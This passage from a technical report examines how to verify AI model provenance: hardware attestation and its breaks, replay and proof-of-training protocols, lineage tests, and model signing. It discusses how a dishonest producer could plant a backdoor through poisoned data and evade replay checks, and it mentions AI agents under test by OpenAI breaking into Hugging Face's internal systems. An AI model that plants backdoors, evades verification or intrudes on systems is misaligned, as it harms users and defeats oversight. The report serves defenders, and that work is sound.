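| Attackers send the firm complaints written to poison the model | Every stage passes |

A verifier who did not know that the contractor was supposed to clean the data would see a shorter but valid chain.

Atlas works as designed in the last row. Its records are true, since the attackers' complaints were in the firm's database and the contractor did train on them. Each check compares a file or program with an expected value, and none examines what the training examples would teach a model. A poisoned dataset can still match its expected hash, so someone has to inspect the data itself.

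C2PA is less careful about this. In its guidance, it says a dataset's hash can be used to verify that a poisoning attack has not modified the data, but a hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed. C2PA also says that a model trained with protected data and software can make "secure predictions", which does not follow.

Truthful records would still help after researchers discovered that a public dataset was poisoned, because a firm could search its records for the dataset's hash and find every model trained on it.

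### What the tests measured

Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs. One adapted BERT, a widely used model for analysing text. The other adapted a BGE reranker, which orders search results by how well they answer a query. The reranker came in versions built on two models, each with about two billion weights, and ran on Intel Xeon processors.

Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly from writing the records. Verification time grew in proportion to the size of the model. Running checks in parallel and reusing earlier results cut that time by up to 50%. A customer checking a model for the first time would probably save less, because they have no earlier results to reuse. The authors call the measurements preliminary and warn that continuously attesting every component would add significant overhead.

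The tests did not measure security. The paper's security analysis names a mechanism that should counter each threat, but the paper reports no attacks on the prototype. For ease of implementation, the verification service is part of the same program that writes the records, so the prototype does not demonstrate a check by an independent party.

Both jobs started from existing models. The evaluation did not include pre-training a large model, which would involve many machines working together. The paper leaves support for that to future work, and full attestation of graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in training large models, to emerging hardware.

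### What Atlas takes on trust

Atlas works as intended only if several assumptions hold:

- The hardware and the cryptography work correctly and have no known vulnerabilities.
- The organisations involved look after their keys, networks and access controls properly.
- Log operators keep accurate golden values and detect tampering with the attestation clients.
- Verifiers check the records properly and publish the results.

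Atlas assumes that log operators can be trusted, but Spoczynski and colleagues expect model vendors as well as independent parties to run the logs. A vendor that runs its own log is then a possible adversary as a producer and a trusted party as a log operator. A customer who doubts the vendor should insist on a log that someone else runs.

A dishonest producer can also do some of the work before Atlas starts recording. Atlas is supposed to expose undeclared ingredients, but a contractor could add poisoned examples to the raw file on an ordinary computer and then present that file to Atlas as the starting point.

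In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out that the hardware reports in existing systems cover only the software loaded at the start, not what happened afterwards. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a training library could change the weights without changing the report. Atlas's client does monitor the work as it proceeds, but if it runs in the same virtual machine as that work, an intruder there could tamper with it too.

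Their remedy, EVOLVE, passes a program's writes to memory through a monitor that records any unauthorised one. They tested it on small classifiers of up to 29 megabytes as they answered requests. With EVOLVE running, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. EVOLVE can't monitor what a GPU writes to its own memory, so it does not yet solve the problem for large models.

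### Attestation for GPUs

GPU attestation has advanced since the Atlas paper. NVIDIA had already introduced trusted execution on its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combined attestation evidence from an H100 with evidence from Intel TDX. The system can attest to pre-training, fine-tuning and compression of language models, and it added less than 11% overhead to common operations.

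The system also has to handle datasets too large for protected memory. Training software reads such a dataset from an ordinary disk in random order, and an attacker who controls the machine could change the disk at any time. The system therefore hashes each item as the software reads it, using a method that gives the same final value whatever the order.

NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the traffic between several GPUs in one server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a check that combines a TDX report on the virtual machine with an NVIDIA report on the GPUs. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the evidence cannot yet include the program that manages the network between the GPUs, or that network's settings. The paper covers groups of up to eight GPUs and leaves connections between servers, which large pre-training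 runs depend on, for later work.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking NVIDIA's design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that the company has published some of the code but that most of the relevant parts remain closed.

### Breaks in trusted hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware that Atlas relies on. The most serious breaks for provenance let an attacker forge the hardware's reports. A producer who could forge them might train a model anywhere, write whatever record it liked and pass all three stages of verification.

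In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that places a device between a server's processor and its memory to watch the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers had extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. They also showed how to use the stolen keys against NVIDIA's GPU protection to run AI programs without any trusted execution environment. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because its design does not cover physical attacks.

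A later attack, DDRop, makes the memory ignore selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the processor can confirm that data is encrypted but not that it is the latest version. The researchers used the attack on an up-to-date TDX system to overwrite the hash of the software loaded at startup, which would let a virtual machine under the attacker's control pass as a trusted one. The attack device costs less than $200 to build. An attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief physical access to the machine.

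Atlas excludes physical attacks from its scope. That may be reasonable for an outsider who breaks in, but it is harder to accept for a cloud provider, which Atlas treats as a possible adversary and which has physical access to its own servers. The same applies to a producer that trains in its own data centre.

Atlas names SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX, as an alternative, but attacks that need no physical access have also broken it. In an attack called Fabricked, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a malicious cloud host could skip two steps during startup, then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method for extracting the secret behind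 the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported the Mior attack, another way to forge attestation reports on SEV-SNP.

Better hardware is unlikely to solve this problem soon. The TEE.fail attack works because the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for robust fixes in the processors is not realistic. It proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the hardware's evidence, which may be sensible but means that the customer must again trust somebody's reputation. Cryptographic proofs can remove the need for trusted hardware, but they require much more computation.

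### Checking records before use

Atlas mainly adds mechanisms on the producer's side. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) focuses on the organisation that receives the model and proposes a gate that every model, dataset or software package must pass before it enters a trusted system.

The gate checks for two sets of signed claims, each tied to the hash of the file. Training claims cover the data, code, settings and computing environment used to train a model. Release claims cover what a user needs to know to run the model safely, such as whether its files contain custom code, what scanners found, and which permissions it needs. The gate then allows the file, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to review.

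In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, in a format that can run code when opened. The gate scans the files, quarantines the model and records what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. If the team also has a tool for opening the model in isolation, and the model tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block it.

This is a more practical starting point than Atlas for most firms, because it gives them a rule for models with poor records. But it provides weaker evidence about training, because the claims do not have to come from a trusted execution environment and a dishonest producer can sign false ones. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that static checks cannot fully detect backdoors.

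Their position paper proposes tests but reports no results. They would count an attack step as covered if at least one of the gate's rules responded to it. That could overstate the protection, because a gate that quarantined every model would score well. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless files, which would reveal such a gate.

Other proposals record more detail. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) presents FG-Trac, which logs how individual examples move through preparation, training and prediction, and estimates their influence on the model. This could help an investigator trace a bad answer to particular training examples. FG-Trac depends on operators not bypassing or suppressing the logging, so it offers little protection against a dishonest producer. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds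 a broader shift from editable logs to records that outsiders can verify cryptographically.

### Who publishes such records

Intel has released part of Atlas as an open-source tool. The documentation for Intel Labs' *atlas-cli 0.3.0* warns that the code is unstable and not intended for production use. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller explain in *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance* that the tool creates a signed record after a job such as fine-tuning has finished, and that using TDX is optional. Intel Labs supports TDX only on certain Google cloud machines.

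Without TDX, the tool provides much weaker evidence than the full design. The user types in the producer's name, supplies the signing key and links a dataset to a model with a command. The resulting record proves that the holder of the key made those claims about those files, but not that the model was trained on that dataset.

Neither Intel's announcement nor the tool's front page names a producer that publishes Atlas records with its models. C2PA links to a public example from the company Metaphysic, but this is a demonstration dataset with three portions of one video file each. A defender choosing a model today should therefore not expect to find a complete chain of records.

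### What a defender may assume

If a complete chain did exist and passed all three stages, the assumptions would depend on who the adversary was:

| Adversary | Power over the training data | Power over the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The hub's staff, or an intruder there | No undetected changes after the first hash | No undetected changes |
| An intruder in the cloud with no physical access | No undetected changes after the first hash, unless they exploit a flaw in the hardware or the training software | The same |
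| A stranger whose material the producer collects | Contribute | Influence |
| A cloud provider willing to tamper with its own servers | Make Arbitrary Changes | Make Arbitrary Changes |
| A dishonest producer using its own servers | Make Arbitrary Changes | Make Arbitrary Changes |
| A dishonest producer using an honest provider's servers and training software that the verifier has reviewed | Make Arbitrary Changes | Influence |

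In the last case, the producer cannot set individual weights by hand because the reviewed software computes them from the data. But the producer can still choose what the data contains, which gives it enough influence over the weights to plant a backdoor.

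## Checking a producer's account of training by replay, proof or comparison

A producer that trains on its own servers may be able to forge the hardware reports that Atlas depends on, so a customer who suspects the producer needs a way to check the training itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes one that needs no special processor. The producer gives a verifier its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier re-runs parts of the training to see whether the data leads from one copy to the next, and must keep all of this material secret.

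### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

Training is a long series of steps that each adjust the weights slightly to fit one batch of examples. Producers of large models routinely save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, at intervals.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) uses checkpoints to settle disputes about who trained a model. The trainer keeps the checkpoints and a list of the examples used between them. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training steps in each and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A thief who stole only the finished weights has no checkpoints, and Jia and colleagues argued that faking a convincing series would take at least as much computation as training the model.

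The comparison needs a tolerance, because two machines that carry out the same training steps end up with slightly different weights. CleverHans' blog post on the scheme, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), gives a tolerance of about a hundredth of the average distance between two models trained independently in the same way.

Forgers can exploit that tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented the first attacks within five months. Choi and colleagues explain that a forger can claim a "random" starting point already close to the finished weights, or add noise to the training examples so that each step moves the weights towards their final values. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), which several of the scheme's inventors co-wrote, describes attacks that always pass the original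 check. Nobody had a precise enough model of how hardware noise affects training to tighten the tolerance properly.

A dishonest producer is harder to guard against than a thief, who gains only if forging a training record takes less compute than training. A producer that wants to hide a backdoor has already trained the model and may use much more compute to forge the record. Choi and colleagues therefore aim to stop any computationally feasible forgery, even one that takes far more compute than training.

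### Committing to the data before training

Their protocol has six steps:

1. The producer hashes every training example, joins the hashes to a random number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a *seed*.
2. A public procedure turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. The last examples in that order are held out of training.
3. The producer trains as usual and saves checkpoints. The steps between two checkpoints form a segment.
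4. The verifier receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and checks the starting weights.
5. The verifier looks for signs of trouble in every segment, mostly by testing whether the model has memorised a small sample of the data it supposedly just trained on.
6. The verifier replays the suspicious segments, along with a few chosen at random.

The seed makes both of the older tricks much harder. A forger cannot choose convenient starting weights, because the data determines them. A forger also cannot craft examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because changing one example changes the seed, which reshuffles the whole dataset. The forger would have to craft each example without knowing what the weights will be when training reaches it.

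The memorisation test in step 5 relies on the model's *loss*, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts an example. For each example in the sample, the verifier calculates:

memorisation = average loss on the held-out examples − loss on this example

If the average held-out loss is 3.2 and the loss on a training example is 3.0, the memorisation is 0.2. Choi and colleagues found that this value tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on an example, then slowly declines. So memorisation of the data for segment 7 should be highest at checkpoint 7, and a made-up checkpoint should show no such peak.

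In step 6, the verifier divides the distance between the replayed and claimed checkpoints by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. A large result suggests the producer did something other than what it declared.

### Four attacks on GPT-2

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a small version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They also tested the memorisation effect on Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. Pythia's developer publishes the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in the larger models, and in the smallest it faded towards the end of training.

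They then simulated four kinds of cheating:

| What the producer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one training run to the end of another, to hide what the second run learned early on | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no memory of the segments before it |
| Disguises the jump with invented checkpoints partway between the two runs | The invented checkpoints have not memorised their own segments' data |
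| Trains on extra data without declaring it | The weights move unusually far in that segment, and a replay ends somewhere else |
| Claims data that it did not use | Too many of the claimed examples show little memorisation |

The memorisation test could not detect extra data, because the verifier cannot test examples that the producer never disclosed. In these trials, the researchers added either 50% more web text or 5% of computer code to one segment. Both additions caused a visible spike in how far the weights moved, and replaying the segment confirmed that something was wrong.

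The tests for missing data left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment and estimated an upper limit on the missing share. The limit was close to zero for honest segments and clearly higher even when only 5% was missing. The limit was also useful on the two larger Pythia models but too loose to be useful on the smallest.

With a 1% sample, the tests in steps 4 and 5 take about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training, not counting the replays. The verifier also needs hardware that can repeat segments of the run, which could be hard to get if the producer trained on specialised machines.

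Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not detect small additions of data or small edits to the weights, either of which could insert a backdoor. A producer might also disguise a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The researchers tested each attack separately, and a combination might defeat defences that work against each one. For example, a producer that adds some data and drops the same amount would avoid the spike in how far the weights move.

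The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, because the model produces those answers during training and the producer cannot commit to them in advance. Many current assistants go through a stage of reinforcement learning, and for them a verifier could check only the training before that stage.

Later research has not closed these gaps. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to deliberate forgery as unsolved. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) tested several forgeries against a newer scheme and found that the one most like honest training was the hardest to detect. A producer hiding a backdoor would have a forgery of this kind, since almost all of its training would be honest.

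### The chance of replaying the right segment

Suppose a producer falsified k of n segments and the verifier replays m of them, chosen at random. The chance that every replayed segment is honest is

(n − k)/n × (n − k − 1)/(n − 1) × …, with m factors in all,

and the chance of catching the producer is 1 minus this product. With 18 segments, 3 of them false, and 3 replays, the verifier misses all the false ones with probability 15/18 × 14/17 × 13/16, or about 56%, and so catches the producer about 44% of the time. Other cases work out as follows:

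| False segments out of 18 | 1 replay | 3 replays | 6 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 17% | 44% | 73% |
| 9 | 50% | 90% | 99.5% |

Replaying a random sample of training segments works well against a producer that lied about half the run. When only one of n segments is false, replaying m of them catches it with probability m/n, so a verifier who wants to be 95% sure of catching it has to repeat 95% of the training.

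Replaying a false segment may not expose a small amount of poison, although the table assumes that it always does. If the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack had 1,000 tokens each, together they would make up about 0.05% of one of the GPT-2 segments, which each contain some 490 million tokens. The share of computer code that Choi and colleagues added in their test was a hundred times larger. With so little poison, the replayed weights might differ from the claimed ones by less than the tolerance for hardware noise.

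Spreading the documents over the whole run would hide them even better. About 14 would be in each segment, making up 0.003% of it. Every segment would then be false, including any the verifier replayed, but the verifier would probably still notice nothing.

A producer could even include the poisoned documents in the training data it declares. Every replay would then match and, as with Atlas, someone would have to inspect the data to find them.

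### Making replays match exactly

The tolerance is necessary because a replay usually does not give exactly the same weights. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Different types of GPU split up large sums differently, and the small discrepancies grow over millions of operations.

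*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to control differences between machines' results. The producer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the model needs, then round after each intermediate operation. This removes most discrepancies, but not those where the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one machine gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3.

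The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice. The trainer does this only when a result is far enough from the nearest rounded value, because copying the direction can otherwise cause a mismatch. For example, suppose the trainer gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, while the auditor gets 1.9999. Copying "down" would give the auditor 1, although ordinary rounding would have given both of them 2.

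With this method, three different NVIDIA GPUs produced identical weights, both when training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and when fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

When training can be reproduced exactly, disputes are simple to settle. The trainer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree from the hashes of their checkpoints. If the roots match, both runs produced the same checkpoints. If the roots differ, they compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then only has to repeat the training from the previous checkpoint to that one to see who is wrong.

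Undeclared poison would be much harder to hide from this check, because even one extra document should change the weights and therefore the hash. But the auditor has to repeat the entire run. A customer could probably afford that for a short fine-tuning job, but few auditors could afford it for a large commercial model. Replaying only a sample of segments exactly would remove the tolerance, but a producer that falsified one segment would again have a good chance of escaping detection.

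### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that a calculation gave a stated result, without revealing anything else about the secret inputs. A producer could publish commitments to its dataset and weights, which work much like hashes, then prove that the declared training procedure produces those weights from that dataset. The proof would cover every step, not just a sample. Unlike replay, it would not require the producer to show anyone its data, and unlike Atlas, it would not depend on the hardware being secure.

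The data could still be poisoned, and now nobody outside the producer would have seen it. A system called ZkAudit partly addresses this by letting auditors ask the producer to calculate something about the hidden data or weights and prove the answer, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. For example, an auditor might ask whether a particular poisoned document is in the dataset, but would first have to know what to look for.

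The time needed to produce a proof is the main obstacle. Of the earlier systems compared in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen proves training steps for the largest model, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. It takes 882 seconds to prove one step. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps, as many as in the GPT-2 experiment, would take about 184 days, even though the classifier is less than a tenth of GPT-2's size. The customer can check a proof in only 130 milliseconds.

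Proofs of fine-tuning may become practical sooner. LoRA, a common technique, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so there is less to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 16.8 seconds of proving per step in its less demanding setting. At that rate, ten thousand steps proved one after another would take about 47 hours. *VeriLoRA* (2025) also proves LoRA fine-tuning without revealing the weights or the data.

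In the newest work, Liang and colleagues report much better figures: 131 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, and less than half a second to check it. However, the proof covers only how well the finished model scores on some test text, not the training data or how the producer arrived at the weights. The producer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the text, so it cannot tune the model to the test or substitute a better one. But a backdoored model would still pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger.

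The 131-second figure covers only one passage of 512 tokens, and it is a sum of timings for separate operations run on artificial numbers. Committing to the weights would take roughly another half-hour, though the producer has to do that only once per model.

### Testing whether a model descends from the one it names

If a defender can't check how a producer trained a model, they may still be able to check which weights the producer started from. Uploaders often say their model is fine-tuned from a famous one, which lends it some of the famous producer's reputation. Others claim to have trained from scratch when they copied someone else's weights.

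Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution, a set of definitions, counts one model as a descendant of another if a chain of copying, further training, compression, merging or distillation (training one model to imitate another) connects their weights. Sharing a design, a vocabulary or a training dataset does not count. For example, Llama 2 and Open LLaMA have the same design, but neither descends from the other because their developers trained them separately.

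Cisco also makes a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, which compares two models in two stages. It first compares their configurations and, if the result is inconclusive, compares their weights in five ways. One is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. It would typically be within about 0.001 of zero for two unrelated lists of a million weights that average zero, and should be close to 1 for a model and its lightly fine-tuned copy. The other four comparisons include the relationships between the numbers that represent each token, and how the size of the weights varies from layer to layer. The tool combines all five into a score from 0 to 1, and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin.

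Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and the kit misclassified four. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes the failures as cases of extreme change, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four much smaller layers. These appear to be cases of descent. If so, the kit missed 4 of the 55 related pairs, or about 7%, and wrongly linked none of the 56 unrelated ones.

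Zero errors in 56 pairs is a good result, but the test was small, and the true error rate could still be about 5%. Even a 1% error rate would produce an average of 1.5 false matches when a user compares one model with the roughly 150 in Cisco's database. The test also seems to have left out models that somebody had disguised. Choi and colleagues point out that a programmer can reorder the units inside a neural network without changing what it does. This would make a direct comparison of the weights unreliable, though some of Cisco's other measures should still work.

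Faking a relationship is easier in the first stage, because anyone can copy a configuration. A defender who suspects a lie should insist on comparing the weights.

Other tests compare how models behave. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, used both approaches on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen. For each model, they found the 100 others that behaved most like it in a catalogue of 1,159. For the Nemotron models built from Qwen, 28.1% of these neighbours were Qwen models, compared with 14.9% of the whole catalogue. Three groups of Nemotron models (built from Qwen, from NVIDIA's own models and from Meta's Llama) came out in the expected order, and a pattern this strong would arise by chance about twice in 100,000 tries.

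This is strong evidence about the groups but weak evidence about any one model. The share of Qwen neighbours ranged from 0% to 54% among the Nemotron models built from Qwen. It ranged from 1% to 38% among those built from NVIDIA's own weights, perhaps because NVIDIA used Qwen to generate training data. A defender who looked only at behaviour could easily put a model in the wrong group. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that similarity does not prove descent.

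When the evidence is unclear, Cisco labels two models independent, because a false match could lead to someone being wrongly accused of breaking a licence. A defender checking whether a model inherited a flaw should probably treat a doubtful match as a reason to investigate instead.

### What a dishonest contractor could still have done

In the Atlas example, a firm hired a contractor to fine-tune a text model on its customers' complaints. If the firm suspects the contractor of lying, its assumptions depend on which check the contractor has passed:

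| Check | Contractor's power over the training data | Contractor's power over the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model descends from the base model it names | Make Arbitrary Changes | Make Arbitrary Changes |
| Choi and colleagues' protocol, with a few segments replayed | Make Limited Changes | Make Limited Changes |
| An honest auditor exactly replays the whole run on the firm's own copy of the data | No undetected changes | No undetected changes |
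| A zero-knowledge proof covers the whole run and names the firm's dataset | No undetected changes | No undetected changes |

The descent test removes none of the contractor's capabilities, because the contractor can start from the genuine base model and then add a backdoor. This job is short enough that the firm should pay for the full replay. Even after the replay, the firm must assume that customers could Contribute to the data through their complaints and so Influence the model.

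The last two rows depend on the firm having supplied the data. A laboratory that sells a finished model chose the data itself, so it could still Make Arbitrary Changes to the dataset, and thereby Influence the weights, even if the replay or proof were perfect.

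## Signed models and the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Replaying a training run or proving it correct takes a lot of computation and requires the producer's help. Signing the finished model takes much less computation, but it only lets a user check whether the downloaded files are the ones the producer released. Users of Hugging Face had good reason to check this in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the hub's internal systems.

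### One signature for a whole model

A model usually comes as a set of files that hold its weights, configuration, vocabulary and chat template. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues worked through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, to develop a format for signing the whole set at once, which they describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). The signing software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a *manifest* and signs the manifest. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.

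Signing each file separately would let an intruder mix files from different versions of a model. Suppose a laboratory releases a model with a faulty chat template and corrects the template in version 2. An intruder could combine version 2's weights with version 1's template, and all the signatures would still be valid. A signature over the manifest also covers which files belong together.

In the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), engineers from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies add that a manifest saves time because a computer can hash many files at once and users can check only the files they need.

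If an intruder replaces only the weights of a signed model, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If they correct the manifest too, the producer's signature no longer matches it. They can then delete the signature, which works against any user who accepts unsigned models, or sign the new manifest themselves, which produces a valid signature that isn't the producer's.

The intruder could also add a new file, such as a pickle file that the loading software will open, without changing any of the listed files. A program that checks only the listed files would miss it. The Coalition suggests that hubs could reject packages with files that are not in the manifest, and users would be wise to do the same.

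### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

A producer can sign with a key that it keeps for years. This is simple, but anyone who copies the key can sign in the producer's name until somebody notices. The Coalition gives the SolarWinds attack of 2020 as an example, but it is a poor one. Intruders inserted their code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result itself, so better protection for the key would not have helped.

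The alternative is Sigstore, the free signing service that also keeps public transparency logs. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for models. Signing works like this:

1. The person or program that is signing logs in to an identity provider, such as Google.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
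3. The software signs the manifest with the new key.
4. It records the signature and certificate in the transparency log, and the producer uploads proof of the log entry along with the model.

Users can still verify the signature years later, because the log entry shows that it was made before the certificate expired. But anyone who takes over the producer's account can sign as the producer, so the login matters as much as a long-lived key would.

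An insider with the right login can sign a model, and the company will find out only if someone is watching the log. Sigstore's claim that the log stops a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them is therefore too strong.

### Knowing whose signature to expect

To verify a model, the user gives the checking tool the model, the signature file, the identity they expect (such as release@lab.example) and the provider that vouches for it (such as Google). The tool checks that the certificate names this identity and that the signature matches the manifest. It then hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the results with the manifest.

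The user has to know the producer's signing identity before verifying a model. Sigstore issues certificates to anyone with a suitable account, so a valid signature alone does not show that a model came from its claimed producer. An attacker could register release@1ab.example, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and sign a doctored model. If the user copied the expected identity from the doctored model's page, verification would succeed. The user needs to get the identity from a source the attacker does not control, such as the producer's website or an earlier release they have already verified.

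Long-lived keys have the same problem, because the user needs the right public key or certificate. The Coalition also recommends checking as close to use as possible, ideally just before the program loads the model into memory. A check at download would not detect later changes to the file on the user's disk.

### Signing at NVIDIA and Kaggle

NVIDIA distributes models through its own catalogue, NGC. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, using the OpenSSF format. A signed model has a badge on its page, and a user can verify it in four steps:

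1. Install the free checking tool.
2. Download the model and its signature.
3. Download NVIDIA's certificate.
4. Run the check.

NVIDIA recommends comparing the tool's own hash with the expected value at step 1, since a fake tool could approve everything.

Step 3 is weaker than it looks because the user fetches the certificate from the NGC service, which also supplies the model and the signature. An intruder who controlled that service could replace all three, and a first-time user would see a successful check. A user who had saved the original certificate, or who compared the new one with a copy from elsewhere, would notice the change.

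The Coalition advises signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. NVIDIA signs just before it publishes, so its signature does not rule out such a change. The signature also may not identify who trained the model. The example on NVIDIA's page is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the signature shows that NVIDIA published that package. To check that the weights are the ones Meta released, a user would have to compare them with Meta's files or trust that NVIDIA had done so.

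Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, has tried automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the format, but calls its work a prototype and an experiment. When someone uploads a model with the normal tools, Kaggle obtains a Sigstore certificate for the uploader's Kaggle identity and signs the model in the background. Kaggle also verifies the signature and displays the result, and users can repeat the check themselves.

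This removes the tedium that probably kept many uploaders from signing, but it means the hub must vouch for its own users. Someone who steals an uploader's password can get a valid signature, and an intruder with enough control over the hub's login system could probably get one for any account. The Coalition's claim that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor can be true only if the producer signs with a key or login that the distributor does not control.

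Chaudhuri and colleagues noted that few uploaders on Hugging Face signed their files in 2024, and no newer figures appear to be available. NVIDIA's policy covers only the models it publishes in its own catalogue. A defender should therefore expect most models on public hubs to be unsigned. Even when a model is signed, the signature has no effect unless the developer's code checks it.

### Maturity levels and bills of materials

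The Coalition describes three levels of maturity in signing:

| Level | What the producer signs | What a customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The finished model | Who signed it, and that it has not changed since |
| 2 | The model and its links to the models and other assets it came from | Which signed assets the producer says it used |
| 3 | Detailed claims about how the producer made the model and how it performs | Whether those claims satisfy the customer's own rules |

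NVIDIA's announcement describes level 1. A complete set of Atlas records would reach level 3, with trusted hardware supporting some of the claims. At level 3, a customer's software could automatically reject any model whose producer reports using a forbidden dataset. The Coalition warns that customers at level 3 will often have suppliers at level 1, and so need rules for models with incomplete records.

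An *AI bill of materials* is one way to organise these records. It lists what went into a model, such as the base model, datasets and training software, ideally with the version and hash of each. A customer can't learn any of this from a level 1 signature.

Like Atlas's records, the list is most useful after something goes wrong. If a firm learns that attackers controlled a popular data augmentation library for two weeks, it can search its lists for models that used the bad version. OpenSSF plans to connect signing to GUAC, a tool that would generate these lists. But a bill of materials includes only what the producer knows about and chooses to declare, so even a signed one may be incomplete.

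Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a related framework for recording how ordinary software was built and protecting that record. The Coalition suggests computing one hash for a whole model so that a SLSA attestation can refer to it. Cesarano and Monperrus, however, argue that SLSA and in-toto, the format OpenSSF uses for its manifests, cannot represent the ancestry of AI models, because a model may have several parents from different organisations and repeating the training gives a different result.

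The objection seems too strong for simple cases. A record could name two parent models by their hashes, much as an Atlas record names its inputs. The harder problem is that the organisations that made the parent models may have kept no records.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature from the expected identity shows that someone who controlled that key or login signed the manifest, and that the listed files have not changed since. It doesn't show that the signer trained the model, that the training data was clean or that the signer meant well.

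Signing more claims does not solve this, because a valid signature shows only that the signer made the claim, which may be false. The Coalition goes too far when it writes that consumers can believe what an attestation contains once its signature checks out.

The Coalition says customers can respond to a false claim by trusting the signer less. This gives producers a reason to be honest, especially those with a valuable reputation, but it does not protect customers who have already used the model. Elsewhere in the paper, the Coalition is more careful and acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

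### The break-in of July 2026

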